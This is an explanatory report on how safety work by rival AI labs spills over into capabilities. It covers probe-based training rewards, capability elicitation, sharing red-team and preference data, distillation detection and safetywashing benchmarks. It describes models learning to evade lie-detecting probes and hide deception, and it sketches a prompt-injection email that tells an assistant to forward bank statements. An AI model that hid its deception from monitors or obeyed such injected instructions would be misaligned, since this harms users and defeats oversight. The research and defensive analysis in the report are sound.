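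Both sides had few examples to support their arguments. The later models somewhat strengthen the argument for caution, though the gain took years and depended on several other inventions. Publication at least gave everyone the finding at the same time. If Anthropic had shared it with a single competitor under a safety agreement, that competitor would have had a private head start on a more efficient design.

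### Diagnosing what to change

Developers can also study an existing model to decide what to change. Tan and colleagues describe several methods for converting a transformer into a hybrid that needs less computation. One method, from 2025, makes a copy with a lighter mechanism in place of attention and trains it to imitate the original. It then restores attention one layer at a time, measures how much closer the copy's predictions get to the original's, and keeps attention in the layers where it makes the most difference. Another method identifies "lazy" layers, which make little use of distant text, and gives them a lighter, more local form of attention. Most published hybrids still use a fixed pattern, such as three lighter layers for each attention layer, so this kind of diagnosis has had limited influence on leading models so far.

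Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants developers to see and control what a model learns during training. Its essay on intentional design compares training to an "astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers find out only afterwards what their choice of data and objectives did. According to *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a commentary on the plan, the company would split each training update into meaningful components and choose which to apply. If a batch of medical conversations would teach a model both correct dosages and flattery, the developer could keep the dosages and block the flattery, or remove the flattering conversations from the data.

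Some evidence supports a simpler version, in which developers remove an unwanted concept from the model's internal activity while it trains. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on one such experiment, reports in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that the technique "seems to somewhat work".

### Internal signals as rewards

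The clearest measured gains come from using a model's internal activity as a reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire did this to reduce false claims by Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model (*Features as Rewards*, 2026).

Gemma first answered questions on subjects such as biology and law. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the factual claims in the answers and checked them by web search. The researchers used its verdicts to train probes, small classifiers that read Gemma's internal activity. One probe locates claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two other probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores are the main part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

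The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that came from Gemma making fewer errors unprompted, while 13 came from corrections inserted into the answer as Gemma wrote it, and 35 came from those corrections making the rest of the answer more accurate. The same probes and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's false claims by roughly 31%, so detection accounts for much of the benefit. Gemini both supplied the labels and judged the results, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

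Gemma made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not achieve this by saying less. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by two points, and nine other benchmarks moved by a point or less. General capability therefore did not rise, but customers value accuracy, and the method was cheap. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini as the judge. The researchers would next like to try the method on flattery and on making code more concise, which is a product feature.

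*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also trains on internal signals. It contrasts this with earlier work that used such signals to detect errors afterwards, or to steer a model towards truthful answers by shifting the activity of some attention heads during generation.

### Training against the detector

Many safety researchers object to this practice and have nicknamed it "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a probe detects lying, and the developer penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can reduce the penalty by lying less, or by representing its lies in a form that the probe does not detect. The probe fires less often in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell which has happened.

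Nanda thinks the danger of training a model against a probe depends on how it is done. Training tends to find the easiest solution, so the probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. He worries more about developers who keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because that may teach the model to evade probes in general. If the probe stays fixed, a developer may still be able to train a new one that works afterwards. He also doubts that interpretability is a dependable test yet, writing, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust."

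Nanda's critics replied that labs will adopt any useful method unless someone has already proved that it hides misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They also disputed his view that adding probes to a leading lab's training would be too much trouble for now, and one commenter estimated that it would take a few days. Nanda conceded that a reward model is more or less a probe on a model's last layer, and labs have trained with reward models for years.

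Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which training could not alter. Afterwards, the probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the copy, which suggests that Gemma had learned to correct itself rather than to evade the probes. But the training run was short and dealt with factual errors, and the researchers accept that more training could change the result. A model that was deceiving its developers would also have more to hide from the probes.

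Nanda also speculates that using these methods purely for capabilities, such as getting tidier code, would damage later audits less than using them to make a model safe. If he is right, a contract that let rivals train on shared detectors "for safety purposes only" would allow only the more damaging use. Even a detector shared only for audits is hard to restrict to that purpose, because the recipient can use its score as a training reward.

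### Critics and graders

Developers also build models to check other models' work. A critic describes what is wrong with an answer, and a grader scores it. Their safety purpose is to help people supervise work that is too long or difficult to check unaided. The same judgments can label training data, as Gemini's did for Gemma, or serve as rewards, as in Constitutional AI and the step-by-step grading of maths.

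A grader can improve a model's answers even without further training of the model. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained Gemma write up to 256 responses to each of its false claims. With 256 to choose from, the picks made by probes of Gemma's internal activity were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma made by rating its own responses from 1 to 10.

A more accurate grader catches more errors for a human supervisor, and it also gives a better training signal and picks better answers for customers.

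### AI systems that do safety research

An AI system that can carry out safety research has the broadest dual use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research, whether on safety or capabilities, into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

To test whether a new reward makes a model less deceptive, an AI system might edit the training code, start several runs, watch for failures and compare the results with an unchanged model. It would use the same skills for capabilities research if its operator replaced the deception test with a coding test. Skill at choosing research ideas is also useful for both safety and capabilities. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

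Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure. An automated researcher can try many changes to a model and keep those that raise its coding score, but a deception score can improve either because the model has become honest or because it has learned to hide its behaviour. Automation could still help safety by producing better oversight tools and by giving researchers more time to supervise, although a company could just as easily put that time into capabilities.

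They found little data on whether AI was raising the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams, and recommended that companies track the difference through staff surveys, tests on research tasks and, where affordable, randomised trials. Competitors could learn a good deal about a company's plans from some of the other proposed measures, such as how it divides its computing power. For those measures, they suggested confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into figures for the whole industry.

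## Testing for dangerous capabilities by strengthening the model

Before releasing a model, a developer may argue that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, even if someone misuses it. The evidence comes from tests on tasks that stand in for the harm, such as breaking into a practice computer network or answering questions about making a pathogen. A low score supports the argument only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Otherwise, an attacker who works harder than they did might get it to do tasks it failed in testing, so safety testers put a lot of effort into improving the model's performance.

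This work is called capability elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as finding the score a model can reach when testers put in about as much extra work as a motivated attacker would. An attacker who gets hold of a model's weights can remove its safeguards with a little further training, so testers need a version that does not refuse. People also keep finding better ways to use models after release. The paper cites Glazunov and Brand, who raised scores on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Elicitation also helps detect whether someone has altered a model to fail tests it could otherwise pass.

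No amount of elicitation can prove that a model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached a model's best performance, because a new tool or more training could always let the model succeed at a task it had failed. Careful testers therefore always have a reason to try another improvement.

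### The same methods in testing and in products

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a company's network. They can strengthen it in several ways:

- prompting: show it a few solved examples, or ask it to reason step by step before acting
- tools: connect it to a command line, a web browser and software for finding flaws
- scaffolding: write a program that splits the job into parts, hands them to copies of the model, keeps notes and retries failed steps
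- repeated sampling: run the task a hundred times and keep the best attempt
- further training: train it on examples of successful break-ins

A team building a coding assistant does the same things with programming tasks. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper on improving reasoning models, lists repeated sampling, search, answer checking and tool use among the ways recent systems get better results. Both teams' immediate aim is a higher score on a set of tasks.

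A tester can tolerate more failure than a customer. One success in a hundred attempts shows a tester that the model can do the task, whereas a customer wants it to work the first time and at a reasonable price. Further training can close much of that gap. *Beyond Correctness* took problems that a model had failed completely, let the model reason for longer, and trained it on the ones it then solved at least once. The trained model needs no answer checker when someone uses it. A safety team that records which tasks a model can do only with extra effort is compiling much the same list of problems.

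The benefit of a scaffold is harder to train into a model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether a model could learn to do alone what another model did with a scaffold. Models of the same size fell short, but larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also shows, assuming a conjecture in complexity theory, that a model limited to short reasoning cannot reproduce some searches that a scaffold can carry out. This limit gives little protection to a lab that shares the scaffold itself, since a rival can run the scaffold with its own model.

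### How much the improvements are worth

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to put such improvements on a single scale. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, they asked how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same benefit. Suppose a developer trains a model with computing power $C$ and then improves it, and an unimproved model would need $C'$ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

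$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a copy trained as a checker chose the best. Together they outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had no checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so generating and checking many solutions improved the smaller model's performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

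Sometimes the gain had to be estimated from a trend. Grading each step of a maths solution improved scores by 8 points, and a model with 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, the 8-point improvement is equivalent to using roughly eight times as much compute ($200^{8/20}$).

The table gives some of their other estimates. The one-time cost is a share of the computing power used in the original training.

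| Method | Tasks | CEG | One-time cost | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, including a calculator and a search engine | Facts, maths and dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Several benchmarks | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| A scaffold that searches and learns from failed attempts | Coding | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Repeated sampling with a checker | Maths | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
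| Training on the model's own checked solutions | Coding | Over 22 | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, usually for under 1% of the original training cost. The researchers cited an estimate of $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4. At that price, a method equivalent to a fivefold increase would replace $200 million of extra computing and cost less than $500,000, not counting staff or the higher cost of running some methods.

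That comparison holds only for the tasks a method helps with; the tools in the first row, for example, did not improve translation. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The published results they used may have come from benchmarks that favored the methods, and a high figure can also mean that a bigger training run would barely have helped. InstructGPT's gain was over 3,900 on following instructions, which its training rewarded, but it showed no gain on many standard language tests.

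Newer models have brought gains of a similar size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, compared OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, with the company's GPT-4o and estimated a roughly tenfold gain on three science and maths tests. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on the group's capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, although the timing alone does not show that they caused it.

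The combined effect of all these methods is less certain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a threefold yearly rise in effective training compute from improvements made after the original training, but calls it "purported" and leaves it out of its initial calculation. Direct experiments give clearer figures for individual changes. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without particular design changes and compared the computing power needed. However, some changes help only in larger models, so a small experiment can miss their benefits.

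### Eliciting a capability or creating one

Rivals who want to test models together might try to limit the joint work to bringing out what a model can already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers a way to distinguish this from creating new capabilities. Li and Liu wrote it to clarify a debate among researchers about what further training does, not to set a legal test.

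Their starting point is training that raises a model's reward while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour, as RLHF does. If the training works perfectly, the new model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving that answer, $R(x,y)$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Training reweights the original model's answers, multiplying each one's probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

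To compare a good answer $y_a$ with a bad one $y_b$, divide one probability by the other and take logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{q^*(y_a\mid x)}{q^*(y_b\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p_0(y_a\mid x)}{p_0(y_b\mid x)}+\frac{R(x,y_a)-R(x,y_b)}{\beta}$$

If the good answer starts out 1,000 times less likely than the bad one, the first term on the right is $-\ln 1000$, or about $-6.9$. The good answer then becomes more likely only when its reward exceeds the bad answer's by more than $6.9\beta$. A gap of $5\beta$ still leaves the bad answer nearly seven times as likely as the good one, while a gap of $10\beta$ makes the good answer about 22 times as likely as the bad one. A modest change in the reward or the penalty can therefore make a new skill seem to appear suddenly, although the model could already produce the answer.

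If an answer's original probability is zero, no finite reward can raise it. But language models give almost any string of words some tiny probability, so a test based on zero probability would classify nearly everything as elicitation. Li and Liu instead use "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Training that makes behaviours in this set more likely is elicitation, and training that expands the set is creation.

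The name of the training method does not settle which has happened. Imitation can create a capability if the examples come from a stronger model or a search program, and reinforcement learning may only amplify what was already there. Li and Liu describe four regimes:

| Regime | The model before training | What produces the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already does the task under ordinary use | Examples or preferences make it more dependable, for instance at keeping to a format |
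| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, but often enough to show up in many attempts | A checker picks out the successes and training makes them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Needs a chain of unlikely steps that it almost never completes | Search, tools or step-by-step grading preserve partial progress |
| Unsupported | Never reaches the behaviour | New data, a different design or a stronger original model |

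Tail reweighting can raise benchmark scores a lot, so it is easy to mistake for creating a new capability. To tell the two apart, a researcher can give the original model many more attempts and see whether it ever succeeds.

Barrier-crossing can produce successes on tasks where reward alone would almost never have one to reinforce. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right one time in ten, it will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If a program checks each step and saves the correct ones, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all.

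Safety testers use search and scaffolds for this purpose, but definitions differ on where capability elicitation ends. Under Google DeepMind's definition, adding these tools is part of elicitation because an attacker could add them too, while under Li and Liu's, training that relies on them to reach new behaviour is capability creation. Two labs could therefore sign a contract allowing "elicitation" and disagree about whether it covers their best testing tools.

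### Why the line moves

The boundary of accessible support also depends on how many attempts a lab makes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a lab that makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a success. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Even if both used the same model and training method, a lab that made ten attempts before training would probably conclude that training had created the ability, while one that made 5,000 would say that training had elicited it.

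Li and Liu accept that the regions depend on the original model, how a program selects words from the model's probabilities, how success is judged, and the computing budget. They present accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single way to estimate it.

That makes it unsuitable as a fixed legal boundary. A contract could specify a model, a grader and a limit of 1,000 attempts per problem, which the partners could at least check. But the next model would solve more problems within that limit, and cheaper computing would make the limit look arbitrary. The partners would have to renegotiate the boundary as their products improved, which would mean discussing what their new models can do.

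Even a stable line between elicitation and adding new capabilities would be in the wrong place for antitrust purposes, because tail reweighting counts as elicitation and can make a product much better. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this category could be large. One interpretation of its results is that training after the imitation stage helps a model use its written reasoning better, drawing on capabilities it already had. If that is generally true, a contract that allowed only elicitation would still let rivals share some of the most valuable methods for building reasoning models.

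The amount of elicitation doesn't provide a clear limit either. Shah and colleagues write that there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done", since some further improvement is always possible. A developer could try to put in more effort than any attacker would, but they think this is probably too cautious and a poor use of safety researchers' time. They leave the right amount open, so a lab can defend almost any extra work on a model's performance as thorough testing.

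Safety buffers are a partial solution. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers might introduce protective measures at a lower capability level than the one they consider dangerous, to allow for improvements that nobody has found yet. With a large enough buffer, joint testers could use a standard set of ordinary methods and keep their best ones to themselves. However, some models would be restricted unnecessarily, and someone would still have to estimate how much the methods missing from the tests could improve a model.

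### The value of the results

Labs could try to avoid the problem by sharing their findings but not their methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) leans toward this approach. It describes some research on dangerous capabilities as being of mutual interest even to competitors, because a company may want to warn others that a new system could help criminals. But it cautions that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". This distinction is hard to apply because, according to the same passage, testers must elicit these capabilities to assess them.

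The results can be sensitive too. On 5 November 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

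The work had a clear safety purpose. METR used the same access to check Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". The public version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, which METR (2026)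 reviewed in March, left out only five passages. The two documents are not strictly comparable, but the difference is what one would expect if evidence about research speed is more useful to a competitor than evidence about sabotage risk.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's explanation, and a developer might have other reasons to keep such evidence private. METR also noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a rival might not have learned as much from it as Anthropic feared. Still, Anthropic let an independent evaluator see the evidence, but not other developers. In a joint assessment by two competing labs, the evaluator would be one of those developers.

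## Red-teaming and preference data as training material for rivals

Labs that test models together collect the attacks they tried, the models' answers and people's judgements of those answers. If they share this data, another lab can use it to look for the same weaknesses in its own model, but can also use it for training.

### One dataset, four uses

Suppose a lab is building an assistant that reads customers' email. A red-teamer, whose job is to make the model misbehave, writes a message with a hidden instruction to forward the customer's bank statements to a stranger. In one answer the model forwards the statements, and in another it summarises the message and warns the customer about the hidden instruction. A rater prefers the second answer. The lab records all this with the model version and the date, does the same for thousands of other attacks, and sends the records to a rival.

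| Rival's use | What it needs | Effect on the rival's product |
|---|---|---|
| Test its own model | The attacks | None directly, but it learns what to fix |
| Train a filter that blocks hostile messages | The attacks, plus ordinary messages for contrast | Safer, with fewer false alarms if the contrast is good |
| Train a reward model | The attacks, both answers and the rater's choice | Answers closer to what the raters liked, including the useful summary |
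| Fine-tune the assistant to imitate good answers | The attacks and the preferred answers | Picks up the content, tone and format of the first lab's model |

Only the first use leaves the product unchanged. The last is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A lab can make the last two uses harder by sending the attacks without the answers or the ratings. The rival could still have its own model answer the attacks, but it would have to pay raters to compare the results.

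### Public and private sets

The best-known public examples come from Anthropic. Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in three batches, the last from models they retrained roughly every week. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports totals of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic also released about 40,000 red-team attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) so that other researchers could reproduce and improve on its approach.

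Other researchers used the comparisons to develop training methods. The 2024 paper trained a reward model on the harmlessness half. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which studied replacing human raters with AI, used both halves along with 92,000 summary comparisons that OpenAI had collected. It therefore drew on preference data from two competing labs to study a cheaper source of feedback, which is as useful for products as for safety.

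More recent sharing has been private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets for prompts about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. The update does not give their sizes. The Forum planned to share some material it considered too sensitive to publish, and to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership.

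### What the records give away

Preference data reflects what a lab tells its raters to reward, so a rival can train a reward model on it to approximate the lab's standards for a good answer. The instructions to raters reveal those standards more directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation describes people prompting a strong model to explain how it grades answers, including its criteria, how it spots errors and how it weighs different factors. A lab that shares its rating guide discloses much of this information in plain language.

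The guide is hard to leave out, because a recipient can misread the labels without it. The 2024 paper, for instance, describes Anthropic's red-team raters as picking the more harmless answer, when they had picked the more harmful one. Since there are only two answers, reversing the labels corrects the error, but a lab that forgot to reverse them would train its reward model to prefer harmful answers.

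Successful attacks show where a model is weak, which could help a competitor's sales team as well as its safety team. The subjects of the attacks also hint at future products. If a third of a lab's new attacks involve making payments, the lab is probably preparing an assistant that can spend money. Dates and version numbers add a rough timetable, and a batch of attacks on models retrained every week would show a rival how fast the work is moving. Removing these details protects the lab's plans, but then the recipient cannot tell whether an attack still works on the current model.

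### How training spoils a test

A test score is useful if it predicts how a model will handle cases it has not seen. Suppose a model resists 70% of new attacks, and its developer trains it on 600 of the 1,000 attacks in a shared test until it resists all 600. If the model has learned nothing more general, it will score 88% on the test (all 600, plus 70% of the other 400) but still fail against 30% of new attacks. A rival that kept the test out of its training might score 75% and have the safer model. Researchers call training on test data contamination. It can happen by accident, for instance when a lab trains on web pages or filter logs that contain test questions.

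Within one project, researchers avoid contamination by keeping some data back. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used more than 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples from each Anthropic dataset. Two-thirds of these test examples were for validation, which normally means choosing between versions of a model, and one-third were for the final measurement. But in joint work, neither partner can easily check what the other has trained on.

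Jailbreak collections and evaluation datasets need opposite rules about training. Labs share jailbreaks so that others can fix the same weakness, and training on them is often the quickest fix. A lab that does this then needs different attacks to test whether the fix worked. An evaluation dataset stays useful only if no recipient trains on it.

Public benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that many public hacking benchmarks were close to saturation, with scores too high to tell the best models apart. Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in CyBench, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. A perfect score alone cannot show whether a model solved the problems or had seen the answers. Finding unknown flaws in real software is better evidence because there was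 no answer to train on. Meserole cited a Berkeley team that found 15 such flaws in 2025 using models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Sharing data about distillation

Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about outsiders who do it on a large scale without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites one estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens and another that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to fine-tune R1.

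It is less clear how much distillation helped. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. Anthropic's public preference data contains about 86,000 comparisons with two answers each, so a shared safety dataset can hold as many model answers as DeepSeek's campaign, which Anthropic called an attack. However, answers to red-team prompts would teach a model much less about coding or maths than answers chosen for that purpose.

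Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported on 6 April 2026 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Some exchange had probably happened earlier, since Anthropic said in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which in some cases helped it identify the lab responsible.

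Companies want to compare notes because a distiller can spread its requests across several of them, leaving each with only a fragment of the pattern. CNAS proposes sharing four kinds of data:

- account indicators, such as a payment card that appears on hundreds of accounts
- network origins, such as the internet addresses that requests come from
- behavioural patterns, such as many accounts using the same template, or switching together to a new model (MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a Claude release)
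- hashed prompts, which are coded fingerprints of the text that users typed

Sharing a list of suspicious accounts carries far less risk of capability spillover than sharing red-team answers, because a lab can do little with the list to improve a model. The exchange still involves commercial information, since accounts belong to customers and traffic after a launch shows demand. CNAS would leave out personal details of legitimate users and commercial information unrelated to the threat.

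False accusations are a harder problem. The Forum acknowledges that every distillation method it describes also has harmless uses. A start-up that asks Claude to grade thousands of its own model's answers may be training on the grades or only using them to evaluate the model. If the three companies share the start-up's name and each cuts it off, a small competitor loses access to all their models at once. Sokhansanj warns that badly targeted measures could keep legitimate open models out of the market. He also notes that Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

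### Detecting and acting

At the June 2026 hearing where Meserole testified, Representative Vince Fong asked what the United States should do to keep the world from depending on Chinese models. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Meserole raised distillation in his answer and said antitrust law had made the Forum "fairly conservative" even about discussing how to identify it. He said "We have not had a conversation" about how to counter it. He was speaking only for the Forum, so labs may have discussed countermeasures elsewhere. His account is compatible with Bloomberg's if members were exchanging some evidence of distillation without discussing a joint response.

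Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August, goes further and says US companies are not working together to stop distillation because they fear antitrust law. Its authors have an interest in that conclusion because they developed a legislative proposal to permit such work. But detecting distillation together is legally different from acting on it together. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says narrow sharing of security information should survive the rule of reason, although case-by-case review slows it down. The Justice Department and the FTC took a similar view of sharing cyber threat information in 2014. However, agreeing to refuse the same customers could look like a group boycott, and agreeing to limit the first release of new models to trusted partners could look like a limit on output.

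The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill introduced in July 2026, would protect some of this cooperation, including coordinated delays. According to Senator Adam Schiff's office, companies would have to limit their use of the information for other purposes and would bear the burden of proof. Boycotts would remain illegal. Besides antitrust law, the Stored Communications Act is also an obstacle because it restricts what providers may disclose about customers' messages and records. CNAS considers it unsettled how that law's exceptions apply to sharing across the industry.

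### Ways to share less

A hash function turns text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. Two companies can therefore compare the codes for their prompts to see whether they received the same one, without sharing the text. CNAS takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist content so that others can remove it quickly.

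Changing a single word in a text produces an unrelated ordinary hash, so a distiller can escape detection by having a model reword each prompt. Hashes designed to match similar texts catch more rewording but reveal more about the content. Hashing also does little to protect text that a rival can guess, because the rival can hash its guess and look for a match. A neutral body could reduce that risk by adding a secret key to the calculation and doing the matching itself.

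The same technique can help with contamination. The owner of a test can give other labs hashes of its questions, and they can search their training data for matches without seeing the test. They will find exact copies but miss paraphrases.

A third party can run held-out tests on each lab's model, keeping the questions and returning only the scores. This keeps the attacks secret and out of training, but the labs don't get the examples they would need to fix a weakness. The questions also become less secret with use. If the tester reaches a model through its developer's servers, the developer can record the questions unless it agrees not to.

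Repeated testing also lets a lab pick a version that scored well by luck. Suppose it submits 20 versions of a model, each of which truly resists 70% of attacks, to a test with 400 questions. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best will score about 74%. Limiting submissions or regularly adding new questions would reduce this problem.

Labs can run their own tests and exchange only aggregate scores, such as the share of email attacks that succeeded. Rivals can't train a filter or a reward model on a percentage, but labs can't use one to repair a model either, and two labs may count success differently. Detailed breakdowns are more useful for safety but also reveal more. A rival that sees a high failure rate on payment attacks learns where the model is weak and what it may soon be able to do. One overall figure for a released model is much less sensitive than monthly figures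 for an unreleased one.

A lab that discovers a new kind of attack can share synthetic examples of it instead of the originals. This keeps customers' messages private and hides which products the lab was testing. The recipient can still build a filter, but synthetic attacks tend to be more uniform than real ones, so the filter may miss the variations that people try. Having a model write the examples is cheap, but training on them is then another form of distillation. The lab could avoid this by having people write a few dozen attacks for the rival to train on. It could also give a third party a separate batch to test whether the repair worked.

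## Measuring and predicting which safety work advances capabilities

Rival developers could decide more easily what to share if they knew which safety work would also make their models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known attempt to separate safety from capabilities using benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It examined whether generally more capable models also score higher on safety benchmarks. Where they do, a developer can train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety score as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

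### The capability score

The researchers began with a table of scores for $m$ models on $b$ capability benchmarks, in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, giving a matrix $B$. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most:

$$w=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\operatorname{Var}(Bw),\qquad c_i=(Bw)_i$$

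Here $w$ is the list of weights and $c_i$ is the capability score of model $i$. The researchers then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The formula holds when no models tie. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

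The table shows five invented models with two capability tests and two safety tests.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | −2.0 | 35 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 0.0 | 48 | 62 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.5 | 52 | 66 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 2.0 | 71 | 55 |

Because there are only two capability tests and their scores rise together, the tests have equal weights of about 0.71. Model A is 20 points below average on both tests, or −1.41 after rescaling, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41 − 1.41), or −2. From weakest to strongest, the models are A, C, B, D and E.

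In the truthfulness order, only B and C swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For resisting flattery, the squared differences add up to 34, and the correlation is −0.7. A developer could therefore expect that, without any safety work, a stronger model would do better on the truthfulness test but worse on the flattery test.

### Results for chat models

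Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks and 26 chat models, the strongest of which were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results on these benchmarks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures below don't cover newer models. The last column uses each model's training compute, where the researchers could find or estimate it.

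| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising models | 77.7% | 77.2% |
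| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
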